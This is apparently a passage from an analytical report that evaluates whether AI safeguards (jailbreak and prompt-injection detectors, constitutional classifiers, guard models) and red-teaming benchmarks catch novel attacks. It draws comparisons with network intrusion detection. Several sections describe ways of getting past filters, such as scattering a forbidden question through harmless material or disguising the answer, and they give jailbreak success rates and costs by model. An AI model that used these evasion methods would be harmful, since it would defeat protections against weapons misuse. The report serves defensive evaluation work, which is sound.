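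This approach makes an incomplete list of techniques more useful, because the list only has to describe known attacks well enough to show that a new one doesn't match them. But someone first has to separate attack prompts from ordinary ones. The detector also needs about a dozen prompts from the new source before the old source stops affecting its decisions, so it would miss the single email that reached the accountant. An attacker could make detection harder by alternating between old and new methods.

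### Evidence from network security

Network security has a longer history with this problem. Companies use detectors to find attacks in "flows", which are records of the traffic between computers. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four such detectors in November 2026 and set each to allow false alarms on about 1 percent of harmless flows. All four caught at least 99.9 percent of known attacks under a random split. Zaro then held out six families of attack, one at a time:

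| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
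| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while the other two are neural networks. The results in the botnet and web attack rows are based on few flows and varied a lot between runs.

Every detector caught distributed denial of service, in which many computers overload a target, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data. But when the neural networks trained on the distributed form, they missed about 96 percent of ordinary denial-of-service flows. Similarity between two attack families is therefore not enough to predict how well a detector trained on one will catch the other.

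The results also depended on chance. The random forest caught more than 80 percent of unseen port scans in two of five runs, but only about a quarter in the other three. Each run used a different random sample of training data and a different random starting point for the detector, so a single held-out test could have been very misleading.

Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. The detectors still caught 90.9 to 99.7 percent of flows after the strongest alterations within a realistic limit, but these rates are almost no help in estimating the averages in the table. Testers of language models could make the same mistake by rewording known jailbreaks and calling the results new.

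A detector can also have a high ranking score and still miss many new attacks. XGBoost had an average ranking score of 0.966 on unseen families but caught only 40.2 percent of their flows. It ranked most attacks above most harmless traffic, but often below the most unusual 1 percent of that traffic, where the alarm threshold was. Similarly, Fomin's detector had a ranking score of 0.912 on unseen datasets, but caught only 59.5 percent of jailbreaks and 53.1 percent of indirect injections at a threshold that flagged 3.7 percent of harmless prompts.

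Zaro also tested two detectors trained only on normal traffic. They caught 10.5 and 4.6 percent of attacks on average, less than the detectors trained on known attacks.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to language models. On a second dataset, the random forest's average was 83.3 percent, and it caught every case of unseen password guessing. Text detectors also start with general knowledge of language, which may help them recognise unfamiliar ways of asking for something forbidden. But the comparison makes it hard to treat near-perfect results on a random split as evidence that a detector will catch new attack families.

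### What "new" has to mean

Each result holds for a particular kind of novelty and depends on something else staying familiar:

| Result | What was new | What stayed familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Akhi: 100% accuracy | The individual prompt | The type of attack and often the opening words |
| Akhi: 75.5% accuracy | Three types of attack, alongside familiar ones | The way Akhi constructed the prompts |
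| Hawkins and colleagues: 92 to 100% caught | One type of jailbreak | The collection and, for three types, close relatives |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*: 99.98% caught | One family of attacks | The attacker's goal |
| Pu and colleagues: 2 to 6% of attacks succeeded | The attack and, reportedly, its operations | In the best cases, what the operations do |
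| Piet and colleagues: 5.5% missed | The date | Reusable jailbreaks written by people, many of them old |
| Qian and colleagues: 45.8 to 64.8% of switches detected | The attack method | A long run of attacks from one source |
| Zaro: 22.8 to 76.2% caught | One family of network attacks | The network and the way it recorded traffic |

The classification affects how hard a held-out test is. If testers divide attacks into many narrow types, the training data will include attacks similar to each held-out type, and the detector will usually do well. Hawkins and colleagues could have made their test harder by holding out all three kinds of privilege escalation together. Zaro's averages would probably have been lower if the two forms of denial of service had counted as one family. A developer could therefore improve a score on "unseen" attacks just by using a more detailed taxonomy.

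The evidence that defences catch new attacks is strongest for reworded versions of known attacks and for new types closely related to those in the training data. Detectors may also catch less similar attacks, but the share they catch ranges from nearly all to almost none, and developers can't predict it. These figures are probably optimistic because, as Fomin acknowledges, attackers who adapt to a defence do better than tests on fixed lists of attacks suggest.

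## Do defences defined by harmful goals catch new attacks?

A safeguard can also check for forbidden subjects, regardless of how the attacker asks. A useful answer to a request for help making a nerve agent has to explain how to make one, however the request is worded. A filter that detects such answers might stop attacks that use techniques its developers have never seen, but it would miss any subject not on its list.

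### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers on this idea. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for what the user sends and one for what the model writes. Both learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals but permits high-school chemistry.

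The developers build the filters in six steps:

1. They write the constitution, including harmless subjects that resemble the harmful ones.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests on each subject, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
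5. The developers train the filters on all this material and on a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
6. They choose how suspicious a text must look before the filters block it.

After each new piece of text the model writes, the output filter estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

These filters rely on knowledge of techniques as well as goals. Their training data includes known jailbreaks, and the input filter learns to block users who try to agree on a code with the model. Sharma and colleagues found that training on more kinds of variation generally made the filters more robust, so knowledge of techniques accounts for some of their success.

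### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outsiders to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. To earn the full reward, a participant needed a single method that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Based on usage logs, participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

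None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine answered more than six at that level, and none answered more than five at full detail. The test wasn't designed to count narrower successes, such as the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic described as nonuniversal.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A filter that blocks nearly half of everything will stop many attacks whether or not it understands them, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version for chemical weapons. They tested it automatically, using jailbreaks that relied on techniques and text changes missing from its training:

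| Measure | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | Over 95% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

This is a good result against unfamiliar techniques. But every attempt concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the filters had been trained on extensively. The filters had also been trained on many other techniques, so we can't tell from this test how well they would have done by recognising the subject alone.

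### Attacks that hid the subject

Anthropic later found that two kinds of attack, reconstruction and output obfuscation, got past this design (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking material, such as code, and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the model answers in a disguised form, for example by using harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals.

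The filters' list included the attackers' goal in both cases, but neither filter had enough information to detect it. The input filter received only the scattered pieces, and the output filter received the disguised answer without the request that explained it.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they added a first check that uses less. In the final system, a probe reads the protected model's internal activations during every conversation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate language model for a more thorough check, and the system combines the two scores.

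The table compares four versions, starting with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design in the first row. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it elicited answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
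| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs much less than the first, but its improvement in robustness is less certain. If it had been as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be luck. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

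The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody in the reward programme had found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

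Attackers who hide the subject of a request tend to get less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to hard science questions and measured how often Claude Opus 4 answered correctly. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one disguise and to 49 percent with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

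### Training on plain requests alone

A cleaner test would train a defence only on undisguised harmful requests and then attack it with jailbreaks. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AttentionSwitch*. Their defence acts on a language model's "attention heads", components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It selects 20 percent of them and learns when to strengthen or weaken their output, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

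The researchers tested it on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, DeepSeek, OpenChat 3.5, Vicuna and Gemma 3. They used nine types of attack, with 235 prompts for each. The results below come from versions trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, although they also tried 60 of each.

The models rejected 96.44 percent of attacks on average when their only harmful examples were plain requests, and 96.58 percent when the examples were a mixture of five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five written by a program called GCG. Including jailbreaks made almost no difference, although the mixture also contained fewer plain requests.

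Obidov and colleagues also trained versions on a single kind of jailbreak. The table gives average rejection rates across the five models:

| Attack | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 92.3% |
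| Six attacks that search for effective text, including GCG | 74.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| All nine attacks | 71.2% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Models trained on plain requests alone rejected most jailbreaks. The version trained on human-written jailbreaks let through fewer attacks, 1.7 percent compared with 3.6 percent, so training on examples of a technique may also help.

Small differences between these versions are hard to interpret because the results depend so much on which 15 prompts the researchers used. On DeepSeek, the version trained only on plain requests rejected 93.2 percent of human-written jailbreaks. The mixed version rejected 72.8 percent, even though its training included some human-written jailbreaks.

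The attacks were also less varied than one might expect from nine types. Six use a model's internal calculations to search for text that makes the model comply, and the request itself usually stays readable alongside that text. None of the nine types consists of requests that are encoded or split into parts, the disguises that caused trouble for Anthropic's filters.

The models did worse when attackers could adapt. Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the version trained on plain requests, so each program could adjust its prompts to the defence. The defended models rejected an average of 85.2 percent of attacks, compared with 59.2 percent for the undefended models. On Llama 3.1, the defence raised the rejection rate for PAIR only from 71.5 to 78.3 percent.

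Other defences have transferred much less well from plain requests to disguised ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested five guard models, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, on disguised versions of harmful examples that all five had recognised in plain form. WildGuard missed 19.8 percent of the disguised examples on average. Aegis Defensive and LLM Guard missed more than 60 percent, and one version of Granite Guardian missed more than 90 percent.

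A detector trained to recognise attack techniques may not recognise harmful subjects. Fomin found that ProtectAI v2, which looks for prompt injections, flagged none of the plain harmful requests in one test. A similar detector from the company Deepset flagged 99.8 percent of them, but also flagged 82.4 percent of harmless prompts.

### Stealing an operator's instructions

AdvGuard had a detection rate of 99.98 percent on unseen attack families, all of which aimed to extract an operator's hidden instructions. The way AdvGuard works suggests that something other than this shared goal explains the result, so it may be weaker evidence for goal-based defences than it seems.

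According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, AdvGuard first checks each query for obvious attempts at theft. It then links the query to the most similar earlier one from the same session, if the two are similar enough. When at least 30 queries are linked and their similarity is unusually high, AdvGuard sends the group to a second classifier. This classifier receives only information about how similar the queries are and how the links are arranged, not the text.

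The held-out test used groups of linked queries, so it seems to have tested mainly the second classifier, which can't detect what users are requesting. The shared goal could have helped indirectly, since someone trying to extract a hidden text may ask for it repeatedly in slightly different words. But the classifier would presumably respond similarly to any attacker who kept rewording a request.

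Two further results support this explanation. One of the four families came from PromptFuzz, a tool designed to test prompt injection in general, and AdvGuard caught all of those attacks when they were missing from its training. The researchers also tried AdvGuard on attacks with other goals:

| Attack | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 93.65% | 10.11% |
| Prompt injections | 94.31% | 4.42% |

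The jailbreaks came from the project that produced PAIR, which also works by repeatedly rewriting a request. The goal had changed but the attackers' behaviour was similar, and AdvGuard still caught most attempts. The first check may have caught many of them, so this doesn't prove the second classifier was responsible. LLM Guard, which judges each query separately, caught exactly the same shares.

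Similar data therefore explains the 99.98 percent better than a shared goal does. To test the effect of a shared goal, researchers would need thieves who behave differently, such as someone who asks a single well-chosen question. Against such a thief, the second classifier would have nothing to analyse, so detection would depend entirely on the first check, which alone caught between 69 and 99.7 percent of attacks, depending on the test.

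### Harms missing from the list

A goal-based filter can miss attacks whose goal is new. Anthropic's chemical-weapons filters, for example, aren't designed to stop a fraudulent email. Developers can add fraud to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filters. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model trained on a fixed set of harm categories and likewise says that operators with a different policy should relabel the data and retrain the model.

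Adding a new harm to a defence is easier in one respect than adding a new technique. Developers still have to think of the harm, but they can write a rule against it before anyone has attempted it. A detector that learns techniques from examples can't be trained on a technique until someone has invented it.

Some newer guard models avoid retraining by reading the operator's rules each time they make a decision. *LPG* (2026) presents one and tests it on PolicyGuardBench, a collection of rule violations by AI agents that browse the web. The guard hadn't trained on this benchmark but scored 77.85 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 59.52.

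Training a guard model on one set of written rules doesn't necessarily help it with another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model whose training was expanded to include policies from PolicyGuardBench. The model's score on the rest of that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but it improved only slightly on two other benchmarks.

Image filters have a similar problem. *SafeVision* (2025) tested several on eight categories, including gambling, bullying and cults, that were missing from its own filter's training data. Each filter received a written policy and four examples. The paper's filter did about as well as general-purpose models, while two other specialised filters did much worse. Those two may have learned to recognise the kinds of images their developers prohibited, but not to apply a new rule.

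Researchers can check whether a filter has only memorised what harmful content looks like by changing the policy and keeping the content the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images that one policy allows and another forbids. A filter that has only memorised what harmful images look like will give the same answer under both policies and get one wrong. The benchmark also keeps some policy definitions out of training. Such tests are fairly new, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticises developers for usually training and testing filters under a single policy.

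A new category name doesn't always mean a new harm. *Shieldstral* (2026) tested its guard model on 90 categories that differed from its training categories in name, scope and level of detail. For example, it split a single crime category into property crime, cybercrime and drug crime. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has memorised labels, but most of the underlying harms were already familiar. Unfamiliar rules needn't concern harm either. *DynaGuard* (2025) tested its guard model on rules taken from IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions.

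The tests with written policies give the guard model a description of what to look for, so they measure how well it applies an unfamiliar rule. This is useful to a company that has just discovered a gap in its policy. The tests can't show whether the model would detect a harm that nobody had written down. A test for that would be hard to design because the testers would have to name the harm themselves.

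### When the purpose isn't visible

Even with a complete list of harms, the text of some requests wouldn't reveal what the user wants. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 programme had some success rewording forbidden questions to resemble ordinary science questions. Sharma and colleagues think these attacks mostly exploited the grading, which gave points for long technical answers even when they had little practical use.

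Their data partly supports this. In a sample of the participants' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only about 16 percent of the time, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. But some information has both harmless and harmful uses, and an attacker asking for it doesn't need to change the question's meaning.

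A user can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. An exchange classifier can connect parts that appear in the same conversation, but not parts spread across separate conversations or different companies' models.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that their filters would still make a long project much harder. They assume that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant. If a project has N steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

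p = 0.6^N

which is about 0.6 percent for ten steps. They present this only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and it could greatly overstate the protection if most steps involve ordinary chemistry that the filters are supposed to allow.

Stricter filters would catch more of these requests but would also refuse more legitimate ones. The 2025 filters increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In the 2026 work, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate for chemists can therefore be much higher than the 0.05 percent average, because they are a small share of users.

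For some attacks, the harm doesn't depend on the subject. The accountant's assistant could have forwarded the same invoice to a colleague without harm. A company could write a rule against sending confidential documents to outsiders, but a filter couldn't apply it without information about which documents were confidential and who worked for the company.

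## What a claim of test coverage can mean

Anthropic tested its chemical-weapons filters on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but with only ten questions. Whether that test was thorough depends on its coverage, which is the share of a stated set of attacks or categories that the testers tried. A claim of coverage therefore has to specify the full set.

Suppose a tester has a list of ten goals and ten techniques. The tester writes one prompt with each technique, and all ten prompts ask for private data. The coverage could be almost anything:

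| Denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Techniques | 10 of 10 |
| Goals | 1 of 10 |
| Pairs of goal and technique | 10 of 100 |
| Prompts that an attacker could write | Close to zero |

A company could truthfully report the first figure, and a customer could easily mistake it for the last. None of the figures measures whether the attacks worked, since a tester can cover a category even if every attack in it succeeds.

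### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In July 2026 the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published a test with unusually clear denominators. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards against misuse. The researchers collected 67 primitives, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and adapted most of them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts.

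| Type of primitive | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the forbidden request, for example inside a document that the model has to complete |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the attack without carrying the request, for example by adding a persona |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply |

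Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If all of these could be freely combined, there would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

attacks, where 18 and 7 include the option of leaving out the transformation or follow-up. Many combinations aren't valid, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million "variants".

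This total depends heavily on how the researchers divided up their list. Adding one augmentation that could be combined with all the others would double the total and halve the share of variants covered by the same tests. The percentage of all possible attacks tested is therefore a poor way to compare two tests with different lists.

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 variants that a program assembled at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand. Together these are at most 0.0015 percent of the valid variants. They used 360 requests as attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests reviewed by subject experts, and half stated their harmful purpose more openly.

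Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested each model and domain in three stages:

1. Try the variant on eight requests from the domain, and continue if at least four succeed.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and continue if at least half succeed.
3. Try it on all 72, and call the variant a universal jailbreak if at least 75 percent succeed.

A variant that failed the first stage in every domain was tested on only 40 of the 360 requests. Another that worked for half the chemical requests could reach the last stage, but the final count would not include it.

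Other researchers use "universal" differently. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models with AI companies, Davies reserves the term for methods that help a user through a harmful process requiring many interactions. Two testers could therefore try the same attacks and disagree about whether they had found a universal jailbreak.

### Results by model and domain

The four main models differed greatly:

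| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, an attacker could reach Grok's weakest domain for $24.

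A variant counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. Most of the random variants were universal in only one domain, while the expert variants were more often universal in three or more. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, so none of the 448 jailbreaks for that model was universal in all five domains.

The reason may be a filter in front of the model. When Timm and colleagues sent Grok 4.5 plain biology requests, its interface rejected more than 80 percent before the model generated anything, but it rejected none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. A tester interested only in biological weapons could have tried many techniques, running all 1,500 variants, and still reported that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks, because the tests covered only one goal.

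Test results also depend on how testers choose variants. On Grok 4.5, 6.3 percent of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert ones. Both searches tended to succeed most often on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. But both searches used the same 67 primitives, so neither could reveal a weakness that can only be exploited with a different primitive.

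### What a thousand failures can show

Random sampling allows a claim about variants that nobody tried. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 variants uniformly at random and all of them fail. If a share p of all variants works, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.3 percent of variants work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws.

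In a space of 100 million variants, 0.3 percent is 300,000 working jailbreaks. Testing 10,000 variants without a success would lower the limit to about 30,000. To be 95 percent confident that none works, the tester would have to try 95 million different variants.

FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't support even the 0.3 percent limit for the whole space. That limit assumes 1,000 uniform draws, but the program divided its draws about evenly among the 23 core strategies, giving each about 43, and some strategies may allow many more combinations than others. If one strategy accounted for half of all variants, 43 failures would still be compatible with 6.7 percent of its variants working, which would be more than three million jailbreaks. Dividing the draws evenly was still a reasonable way to get breadth.

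Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to cost instead. They estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model in a given domain, if one exists. The estimate assumes the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and tries variants in random order. The expert's success on the other two models suggests that a skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts.

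### Jailbreaks that the judge missed

An attack recorded as a failure may also have succeeded without the judge detecting it. FAR.AI used three automated evaluators and counted a reply as a jailbreak only if all three flagged it. Measured against human labels on 600 replies, the evaluators missed 23.6 percent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the other replies.

If these errors apply evenly, a variant that truly works on a share s of requests will have a measured success rate of

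0.764s + 0.023(1 − s)

The measured rate reaches 75 percent only when s is about 98 percent. A jailbreak that works nine times in ten would score about 69 percent, so it probably would not count. For the models without universal jailbreaks, the test is therefore closer to showing that no tried variant works almost every time.

The problem could be worst in biology, where the evaluators missed a third of the real jailbreaks. A variant that worked on every biology request would then score about 67 percent on average and usually fail. Ten expert variants did pass for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but some of the zeros for biology may still be due to the evaluators' misses.

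It is also unclear how often the evaluators would miss a jailbreak on a Claude or GPT model. All 246 real jailbreaks in the human-labelled sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the researchers found no real jailbreaks among them after a second review.

These errors hardly weaken the results for Grok and Gemini. A useless variant would count as a universal jailbreak only if the evaluators wrongly flagged at least 54 of 72 replies, which is extremely unlikely at the measured error rate.

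Timm and colleagues also left out "dynamic" attacks, in which a program keeps revising a prompt based on how the target responds. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. Davies reports that expert testers jailbroke every frontier model they had worked on, although safeguards had made this much harder.

A clean result also applies only to the version and date tested. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July, after addressing the cybersecurity jailbreak that led to the government's June restrictions. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

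### The MLCommons benchmark

The jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons released in October 2026 covers more harms than FAR.AI's test but far fewer combinations of techniques:

| | FAR.AI | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 5 | 11 |
| Harmful requests | 360 | 264 |
| Attacks | 1,500 variants built from 67 primitives | 11 scored attacks |
| Models | 4 main models, all closed | 8, all open-weight |
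| Unsafe replies that the judge missed | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| Safe replies that the judge flagged | 2.3% | 37.9% |

MLCommons chose at least one attack from each of the eight categories in its taxonomy. Because it excluded one attack from the results, the published figures cover seven categories. The taxonomy has seventeen leaves, and eleven attacks can represent at most eleven of them. The same benchmark therefore covers 88 percent of the categories but at most 65 percent of the leaves.

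Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train their models against them. Authorised auditors can see the details, but the public can't check which leaves the testers reached.

The grid of eleven attacks and eleven harms has 121 pairs. Maple and colleagues publish results by harm and by attack category, but not for individual pairs. These results show that role-play was among the most effective techniques and that requests about weapons became riskier under attack, but not whether role-play caused that increase in risk.

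The sample for each harm category is also small. The researchers started with about 12,000 prompts and kept those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely. They ranked these by how many models had replied safely, and two reviewers picked 24 per category, favouring short, clear requests that would be easy to transform. A claim to have covered privacy therefore rests on 24 selected requests, which may not be typical of what attackers ask.

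Across all models and harms, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent for plain requests to 18.65 percent with jailbreaks:

| Harm category | Plain requests | With jailbreaks | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
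| Nonviolent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For the three smaller models, the unsafe share rose by about 21 percentage points on average. Three of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies with jailbreaks than without. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a model recognised the jailbreak and refused, or couldn't understand the transformed request.

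The rate of unsafe replies also varied by technique. Role-play and templates produced them 35.7 percent of the time, and wrappers such as structured data formats 32.8 percent. Encoding, direct orders and the two kinds of perturbation ranged from 12.0 to 14.9 percent. With gaps this large, including the missing category of misleading context could have changed the overall average noticeably.

### Whether judge error narrowed the range

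The rates for plain requests span almost 19 percentage points, but with jailbreaks they span only about eight. Maple and colleagues think this is because models refuse plain requests for some harms more reliably than for others. A jailbreak hides the request, so it weakens refusals most for the harms that models otherwise refuse most reliably.

The judge might have produced some of the same pattern. If a share t of replies is truly unsafe and the published error rates apply evenly, the measured share is

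0.836t + 0.379(1 − t)

The judge's error rate can't be the same for all replies. If it were, the judge would label 37.9 percent of replies unsafe even if all of them were safe, and every rate in the table is lower than that. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, than on the replies in the sample used to measure its errors.

Errors could still narrow the range if they are more common when the prompt contains a jailbreak, and Maple and colleagues say replies to such prompts are harder to judge. Suppose the jailbreaks had no effect and the judge was perfect on plain requests, but with jailbreaks it flagged 16 percent of safe replies, less than half the published false-alarm rate, and missed 16.4 percent of unsafe ones. These errors alone would raise the measured rate for violent crimes from 1.56 to about 17 percent, very close to the published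 figure.

Under the same assumptions, the measured rate for sexual content would rise from 20.31 to about 30 percent, but the published rate fell to 17.67 percent. Judge error could have raised the low rates, but the fall must have another explanation, such as models refusing more often or the judge making different errors for different harms.

Chance also widened the range for plain requests. Each of those rates comes from 192 replies, with eight models answering 24 requests, so the rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe replies. If all eleven harms had the same true rate of 11 percent, the measured rates would still typically span about seven percentage points with samples of this size. The rates with jailbreaks are based on many more replies, but on the same 24 requests.

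The benchmark therefore can't show that jailbreaks make all harms about equally likely. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, but acknowledge that its errors may differ between them.

### Coverage claims in network security

Security software companies have made coverage claims for years, usually about the share of techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue that their products cover. They normally count a technique as covered if they have a rule that should detect it, even if nobody has tested the rule against an attack.

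*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. Carbon Black had rules for 55 percent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, Splunk for 52 percent and Elastic for 48 percent. Counting only rules that the companies rated high risk or above lowered the figure to 25 percent for Splunk and 26 percent for Elastic. Carbon Black didn't publish risk scores. Analysts often ignore low-risk alerts, so the smaller figures may be closer to what the products detect in practice.

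Complete coverage isn't necessarily a good goal. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions and found that 21 of these lacked an effective detection method, often because a rule would raise too many false alarms. Others happen where the software can't monitor them, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media. Adding rules for these techniques could raise a vendor's coverage percentage while making its product worse.

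The researchers then looked at 37 threats, such as particular malware or software flaws, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. Only one threat had exactly the same labels in each product that covered it. Some disagreement is reasonable because one piece of malware can do many things, and two rules might detect different parts of an attack.

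Products also labelled the same behaviour differently. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules that looked for a Windows network tool running with certain options, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as command and control, while Splunk labelled it as exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic might conclude that the attacker was controlling a computer, while an analyst using Splunk might conclude that the attacker was stealing data. Each vendor could also claim to cover a technique that the other appeared to lack.

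ATT&CK's wording is part of the problem. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), four AI models tried to decide which techniques appeared in several public datasets and often split two against two. The study attributes some of these splits to techniques that leave similar traces. It dropped twelve techniques, 17.6 percent of its list, because it couldn't resolve disputes over them, so its coverage figures leave out the hardest cases.

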